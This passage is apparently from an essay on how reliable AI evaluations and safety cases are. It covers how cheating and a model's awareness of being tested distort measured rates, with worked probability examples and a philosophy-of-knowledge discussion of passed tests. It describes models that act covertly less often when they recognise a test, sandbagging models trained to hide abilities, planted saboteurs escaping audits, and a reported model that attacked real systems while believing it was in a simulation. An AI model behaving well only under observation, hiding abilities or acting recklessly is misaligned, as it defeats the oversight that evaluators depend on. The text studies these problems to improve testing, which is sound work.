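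The effect on a time horizon can be much larger than the effect on a success rate. The highest of METR's three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. If a model's success rate fell by 5 percentage points each time the tasks doubled in length (an invented figure), a 23-point change in the measured success rate would produce that difference. METR has also said that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the two higher estimates both exceed that limit.

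Someone deciding whether to give the model real work should count cheating as failure, because the work doesn't get done. Someone worried about what the model might be able to do has more reason to look at all three figures. No single figure is adequate unless the evaluator also reports how often the model cheated and how carefully reviewers checked for cheating. If reviewers in the example above caught only 16 of the 20 cheated runs, the strictest success rate would be 44% instead of 40%.

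To measure how easily a scorer is fooled, an evaluator can include tasks with no legitimate solution as a positive control. Any pass on these tasks must come from an exploit or a scoring mistake, whereas on the impossible tasks in τ-bench, an agent that did nothing could pass legitimately. But a model may be less inclined to cheat on ordinary tasks than on impossible ones, so the pass rate on these controls may not apply to the rest of the benchmark.

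### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and OpenAI published a study of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. In one experimental training run, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Such figures usually come from what a model writes in its reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. It can also say it may be in a test and then ignore that possibility. The rate of such remarks is therefore a poor measure of how much awareness affects the results. Comparing conversations with and without such remarks isn't enough either, because models may comment mainly on the most contrived scenarios, which differ from the rest in other ways too.

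A better method is to vary the cues that a task is a test while keeping the task itself the same, then compare the model's behaviour. The Apollo and OpenAI study reported causal evidence that models behaved covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated and more often when they weren't. So a low rate of covert behaviour in a recognisable test could be partly due to the model's awareness of the test.

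The size of the effect can be estimated from an experiment like this. Suppose a model recognises a test in 70% of runs when the signs are obvious and 20% when they are faint, and it misbehaves in 3% and 7% of runs respectively. If *a* is the rate of misbehaviour when it recognises a test and *b* the rate when it doesn't, then

0.7*a* + 0.3*b* = 3% and 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 7%.

The solution is *a* = 0.6% and *b* = 8.6%. An evaluator who ran only the obvious version would report 3%, about a third of the rate expected in use if the model never mistook real use for a test.

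This calculation assumes that the signs affect behaviour only by changing whether the model recognises a test. Removing an implausible detail might also make the task clearer or the temptation stronger. Evaluators can check for this by changing equally prominent details unrelated to testing. They also need to measure recognition, and if the model doesn't always report it, the estimated difference will be wrong.

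### When awareness makes no difference

Awareness of being tested need not change behaviour. A careful driver may recognise an examiner and drive as usual. Awareness also can't easily inflate a measurement of ability, because recognising an arithmetic test doesn't enable a model to multiply. A model could use awareness to hide an ability, though, as the sandbagging models described earlier were trained to do. Awareness is a more serious problem for tests of what a model chooses to do, because a model that would misbehave elsewhere may be able to behave well for the length of a test.

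Signs of a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In the incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. If that belief made it more reckless, a model that thinks it is being tested may behave worse than it would if it knew the consequences were real.

Showing that awareness makes no difference takes a large experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the 3% and 7% rates above, an evaluator would need about 460 runs with each version of the test. A study with 50 runs of each would probably find no significant difference, even though the rate of misbehaviour more than doubled. Comparing the versions also shows nothing about awareness if the model recognised both equally often, so a study that reports no effect needs to report the recognition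 rates.

### When one policy governs every test

Passing more tests is ordinarily stronger evidence of safety, but Kaur argues that this may not hold for a model that recognises tests. Suppose that when such a model infers it is being evaluated, it adopts a single policy for everything it does under evaluation. The tests can then reveal only which policy it adopted. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that all the results together can't carry more information about the model's safety than the policy does.

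Suppose 60% of unsafe models follow a policy of behaving well in every test, and the other 40% each misbehave in 10% of tests. Acceptable models always behave well. The probability that an unsafe model passes all *n* tests is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ, which has the same form as the miss rate for checkers that share errors. The table compares this with a case where every unsafe model misbehaves in 4% of tests, so that a single test detects the same proportion of unsafe models in both cases.

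| Clean tests | Miss probability if 60% always behave well under test | Miss probability if every unsafe model misbehaves in 4% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% |
| 10 | 74% | 66% |
| 50 | 60.2% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 60% | practically zero |

Since acceptable models always pass, these probabilities are also the likelihood ratios for a clean run. In the first case, the ratio never falls below 0.6. If a model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable before testing, the probability that it is unsafe starts at 50% and cannot fall below 37.5%, however many clean tests follow. After the first 50 tests, another 950 of the same kind barely lower it.

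Kaur offers this argument as a reason to doubt that more elaborate red teaming will overcome the limits on benchmarks for rare harms, but acknowledges that it doesn't prove how tight those limits are. The argument depends on the model following one policy across all the tests. If the model instead judges separately each time whether it is in a test, and is sometimes wrong, running more tests helps. A model that recognises 95% of tests independently and misbehaves in a tenth of the rest would misbehave in 0.5% of all tests, so about 600 tests would bring the probability of missing the misbehaviour below 5%. But tests built in the same way probably share the features that reveal them, so a model that recognises one is likely to recognise the others.

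## What does a passed test justify believing about reliability?

Suppose two engineers run the same test on the same program, and the program passes. The test would have caught a fault if there had been one. One engineer has seen the test catch planted faults, while the other found it in a shared folder and knows nothing about it. Philosophers disagree about whether the second engineer is as justified as the first in believing that the program is sound.

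### Does the user need to know that the test works?

Externalists hold that facts can justify a belief even if the believer is unaware of them, so they would say both engineers are justified if the test is reliable. Internalists hold that believers need reasons they can grasp, and would say the second engineer is not justified because that engineer has none.

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) takes the largely internalist view that people have reflective knowledge only if they understand why a claim is true or, failing that, regularly assess the reliability of its source. The second engineer does neither. Hila accepts that externalist justification explains how people pass knowledge on, but worries that reliable answers from language models will discourage people from trying to understand anything.

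Computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed for computer systems too complex for anyone to inspect fully, combines the two views. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, explain that a belief based on such a system's results is justified if a reliable process produced it, which is the externalist part. But responsible users must also be able to give reasons for thinking the process is reliable. These reasons can come from verification and validation, robustness tests, the system's past record, or experts.

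Melchior's account of checking is externalist about the method, since the user need not know that the method is sensitive. Melchior calls checking reflective when the user does know this. On this view, both engineers have checked the program, but only the first has checked it reflectively.

For testing, this distinction settles much of the disagreement. The test determines whether the second engineer has checked the program, but whether they should release it depends on what they know, because someone who can't tell a working test from a broken one can't base a decision on the difference.

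### Tracking the truth with probabilities

Sherrilyn Roush's account is also externalist, but it replaces Nozick's nearest possible worlds with probabilities. According to Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, a person who truly believes *p* knows it if two probabilities are high enough:

1. P(the person does not believe *p*, given that *p* is false) > *s*
2. P(the person believes *p*, given that *p* is true) > *t*

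If *p* is the claim that a system is sound, and the person believes whatever the test reports, these probabilities are the test's detection rate and specificity. For Test A they were 80% and 90%. The thresholds *s* and *t* depend on how bad each kind of error would be for whoever is judging whether the person knows. Test A might therefore be good enough for a video game but not for a pacemaker.

Roush argues that probability is a better guide than similarity to which errors matter. Suppose you are looking at a tree. In one possible world, a freak cosmic ray has vaporised the tree and now looks just like it from where you stand. In another, landscapers have dug it up and driven it away. The first world may be physically more like ours, but it is so improbable that it seems irrelevant to whether you know the tree is there.

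With this approach, a tester doesn't have to decide which fault is nearest, because every possible fault counts in proportion to its probability. But a disastrous fault that is very improbable hardly affects the average, so a test could meet both of Roush's conditions and still miss that fault every time.

Roush also allows people to know things they don't track, as long as they deduce them from things they know. A tester who knows that a program is correct could then deduce, and know, that no tampered script is hiding faults in it. Critics complained that this makes knowledge too easy to get. Roush replies that rival theories have the same problem, but she also revises the rule to account for how the risk of error grows with each inference. If an argument has five steps and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 77%.

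### A test that might be dead

Suppose each run of a working test has a 90% chance of catching a faulty system, the runs are independent, and sound systems always pass. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the test is broken and passes every system on every run. A faulty system then passes one run with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19, and passes three runs with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.1009.

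| Passes in a row | Test known to work | 10% chance that the test is dead | 5% chance that the test catches only planted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.0595 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.1009 | 0.05095 |
| 10 | practically zero | 0.1000 | 0.0500 |

More runs can't bring the probability in the third column below 0.1, because a dead test passes a faulty system every time. If the test works, the true probability that a faulty system passes three times is 0.001, and an externalist can point to that figure. But a user who doesn't know whether the test works has to use 0.1009.

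If the test catches a planted fault, it isn't dead, and the probability that a faulty system passes three runs falls to 0.001. If one system in ten is faulty, a system that passes three runs then has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being faulty, compared with about 1 in 90 without the planted-fault check. If the test misses the planted fault, the probability that the test is dead rises from 10% to 53%, and a second miss raises it to 92%.

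A long series of passes can also be evidence against the test. Suppose a team runs the test once on each of 50 systems, of which about one in ten should be faulty. If the test works but misses some faults, so that each system has a 91% chance of passing, the chance that all 50 pass is 0.91⁵⁰, or about 0.9%. If the test can't detect faults at all, all 50 are certain to pass. A team that initially saw about a 10% chance that the test couldn't detect faults should raise that to about 93% after 50 passes.

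In the last column, the test may catch planted faults but miss natural ones. Catching planted faults can't rule this out, so the probability of a miss never falls below 5%. To get below 5%, the team needs to run the test on faults that nobody planted, such as old bugs that users reported.

### Who tests the test of the test?

A control is also a test, so it can go wrong too. The tester may have misread the log, or planted the fault in a copy of the program that the test never ran. Ruling out these errors takes another procedure, which could also go wrong.

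The doubt shrinks quickly at each level if errors at different levels are independent. Suppose the control has a 1% chance of reporting a catch even when the test is dead. After a reported catch, the probability that the test is dead falls from 10% to about 0.12%, and a faulty system has about a 0.2% chance of passing three runs. But if the same script runs the test and the control, one bug could invalidate both.

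These calculations use probabilities that also need support, so they don't end the regress. One reply is that we may trust some sources by default, such as eyesight, memory and simple arithmetic, until we have a reason for doubt. On this view, a tester who reads "passed" on a screen doesn't need to prove first that the screen is real. Similarly, Melchior thinks a visitor can check whether the animal at the zoo is a zebra without first assuming that it isn't a painted mule.

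Default trust is easy to abuse, because a developer could trust the test in question by default. It seems reasonable to withhold default trust from kinds of sources known to fail often. Researchers have found faults in evaluation software, which is a good reason to withhold it from test scripts.

A second reply is to look for agreement among independent sources. Suppose each of two gauges is equally likely to be accurate or to show one of five readings at random. If their readings agree, the probability that the first gauge is accurate rises from 50% to 75%. But it wouldn't rise if the second gauge copied the first, or if we were already certain that both gave random readings. Agreement therefore helps only if we already trust the sources somewhat and have some reason to think they are independent.

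Others, such as James Van Cleve, accept circular reasoning about our most basic sources of knowledge. Such reasoning is sometimes more informative than Roxanne's bootstrapping. Someone who closes each eye in turn and sees the same wall in two different colours has used their eyesight to discover a fault in it. The test could have either found a fault or found none, so its result is evidence. But it can reveal only faults that make a source give inconsistent results. If both eyes distorted colour in the same way, the wall would look the same through each, and the test would miss the fault.

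A sceptic can object that default trust looks arbitrary, that agreement is evidence only if we assume independence, and that circular reasoning assumes what it is supposed to prove. Ancient sceptics such as Sextus Empiricus made much the same complaint. No test can answer it, because a deception that affected every source would leave every result unchanged. The objection is a good reason not to claim certainty, but it doesn't help anyone choose between tests, because it applies equally to a test that has caught a hundred planted faults and to one that has never caught any.

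Most users do little checking themselves and rely on someone else. Schmidt and Blatt argue that users who lack technical knowledge usually have to rely on certifiers, which are institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and are open to public scrutiny. Developers would have to give certifiers a "construction model" that lists the system's main parts, the problems they foresee and what they have done about them. This is a sensible division of labour, but the certifier's tests could also be unable to detect failure, so certifiers need to publish the results of their controls too.

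### From tested cases to other cases

A user who relies on a pass usually cares about cases that were not in the test. Applying the result to those cases requires assuming that the system hasn't changed since the test, that it behaves the same way in use as it did when tested, and that its failures aren't concentrated in the kinds of case the test left out.

Melchior argues that only some inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones are sensitive enough to count as checking. If the same program runs on two identical phones, a coding error in the second phone's copy would also be in the first's, so testing the first phone is a way of checking the second for coding errors. By contrast, if the hundredth bulb in a box had a broken filament, the other 99 would still have lit up. Testing those 99 may show that the last bulb probably works, but it doesn't count as checking that bulb.

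For a system that handles many kinds of request, we can state the assumption about omitted cases as a number. If no kind of request is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the failure rate in the test. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in the test is about 1%, so if *k* is 5, the bound for use is about 5%. If some kinds of request occur in use but not in the test, no value of *k* is large enough.

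Kaur describes an extreme case in which all the harm comes from requests that are very rare in the test and very common in use. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 10,000 test prompts but a fifth of real requests. It would have about a 95% chance of passing all 520 prompts in a test.

The same system can be part of a reliable way of forming beliefs for one user and an unreliable way for another. Schmidt and Blatt discuss a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. Its developers designed the map for radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may also contain other sources. An officer who knows this will distrust the map there, while an untrained officer may believe it. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the moral stakes, and it would have to be very high for a radiation map.

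### Recommendations that nobody can mark

People ask language models many questions that have no answer key, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose assessing a recommendation by how widely it holds across changes to the question. Their procedure, called a reliance certificate, checks for changes in the model's preference.

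| Test | Example | Result if the preference changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask it ten more times | No Warrant |
| Reword it | Swap the options, or ask which is worse | No Warrant |
| Narrow the context | Ask about engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| Broaden or shift the context | Ask about high-school students | Basic Warrant |

The recommendation gets the lowest result that applies, or Strong Warrant if the preference never changes. On 100 everyday and professional questions, the number of models' recommendations with Strong Warrant ranged from 9 for GPT-4.1 nano to 36 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The certificate sometimes identified weak recommendations that the models had stated confidently. Two models said they were 100% confident about whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, but both changed their preference when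 the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

Vardi and Sedoc have no ground truth for these questions, so they can't measure the certificate's detection rate directly. They compared its results with how much people agreed on each question. Warrant tended to be stronger where people agreed more, for all seven models, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.59. This supports the certificate only indirectly, because people can agree on a mistake or disagree about a matter of fact. For example, people split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train is more energy efficient per person, yet the certificate gave both Claude models' answers Strong Warrant.

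A second set of 40 questions is closer to a control, because experts had written them or reviewed their intended categories in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's certificates matched the intended category for 60% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 nano's for 30%. GPT-4.1 nano got No Warrant on all ten questions meant to have none, but also on 26 of the other 30. If we treat No Warrant as a report of failure, that is a false-alarm rate of 87%. But on the 30 questions where the experts preferred one option, every recommendation with at least Conditional Warrant matched their preference.

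The certificate compares a model's answers only with each other, so it can detect only inconsistency. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could get Strong Warrant for every recommendation, including wrong ones. They also point out that trying too few variations can only overstate warrant. Each question had eight narrower versions. If those were a random sample of all reasonable narrower versions, finding no change of preference in any of the eight would still be compatible with changes in up to 31% of all such versions. A preference that changes when a question is repeated or reworded is therefore a good reason not to rely on a recommendation, but consistency is a much weaker reason to rely on it.

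### What a safety case should report

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If such an argument relies on a passed test, readers need to know which kinds of failure the test covers, how often it detects them, and how that detection rate was measured. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the system passed because it is sound or because the test can't detect its failures.

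A safety case that relied on an audit like the one Anthropic tried on planted saboteurs could include the caveat that the miss rate may be as high as 63%, even for saboteurs with no training in evading an audit. This would be more informative than stating that auditors found no sabotage.

Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes how often a red-team procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe and against an acceptable one, the number of independent trials, and the resulting likelihood ratio. If nobody can measure the rate against acceptable models, an upper limit is still useful. For example, if an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and at most 30% of acceptable ones, a failed attack has a likelihood ratio of at most 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14.

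Published documents seem to fall well short of this. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials. None reported how strongly the trials depended on one another. These were general disclosures, so the review doesn't show how many formal safety cases state detection rates. But Kaur also observes that laboratories almost never report their success rates against known unsafe models, which suggests that few safety cases could state them.

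Even a safety case with good detection rates would give little assurance about the worst outcomes. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Participants in one large competition found more than 60,000 exploits against 19 AI systems already in use.

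The structure of the argument also affects how much a detection rate can justify. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and adequate awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests show Gemini lacks at least one.

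Suppose a model has both abilities, and each test independently has a 20% chance of missing the ability it looks for. If the case requires only one test to show an inability, this dangerous model passes with probability 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If both tests must show an inability, the probability is 0.2², or 4%. Readers therefore need to know each test's detection rate and how the argument combines the results.

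The reviewers also question whether severe harm requires such stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required anyone to hide anything. If a model could cause severe harm in a similar way, even a perfect test for stealth would not detect the danger, and repeating the test would not help.

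Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the test results by asking whether the results were more likely if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. They found the exercise valuable for examining the evidence, but its outputs were not directly useful. Measured detection rates would give such an exercise firmer numbers.

The reviewers would also like a safety case to specify how long it remains valid. Developers want models to have some of the abilities that would undermine DeepMind's argument, such as situational awareness, because they make models more useful. Ordinary product improvements can therefore make a pass outdated, so the reviewers recommend stating in advance what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.
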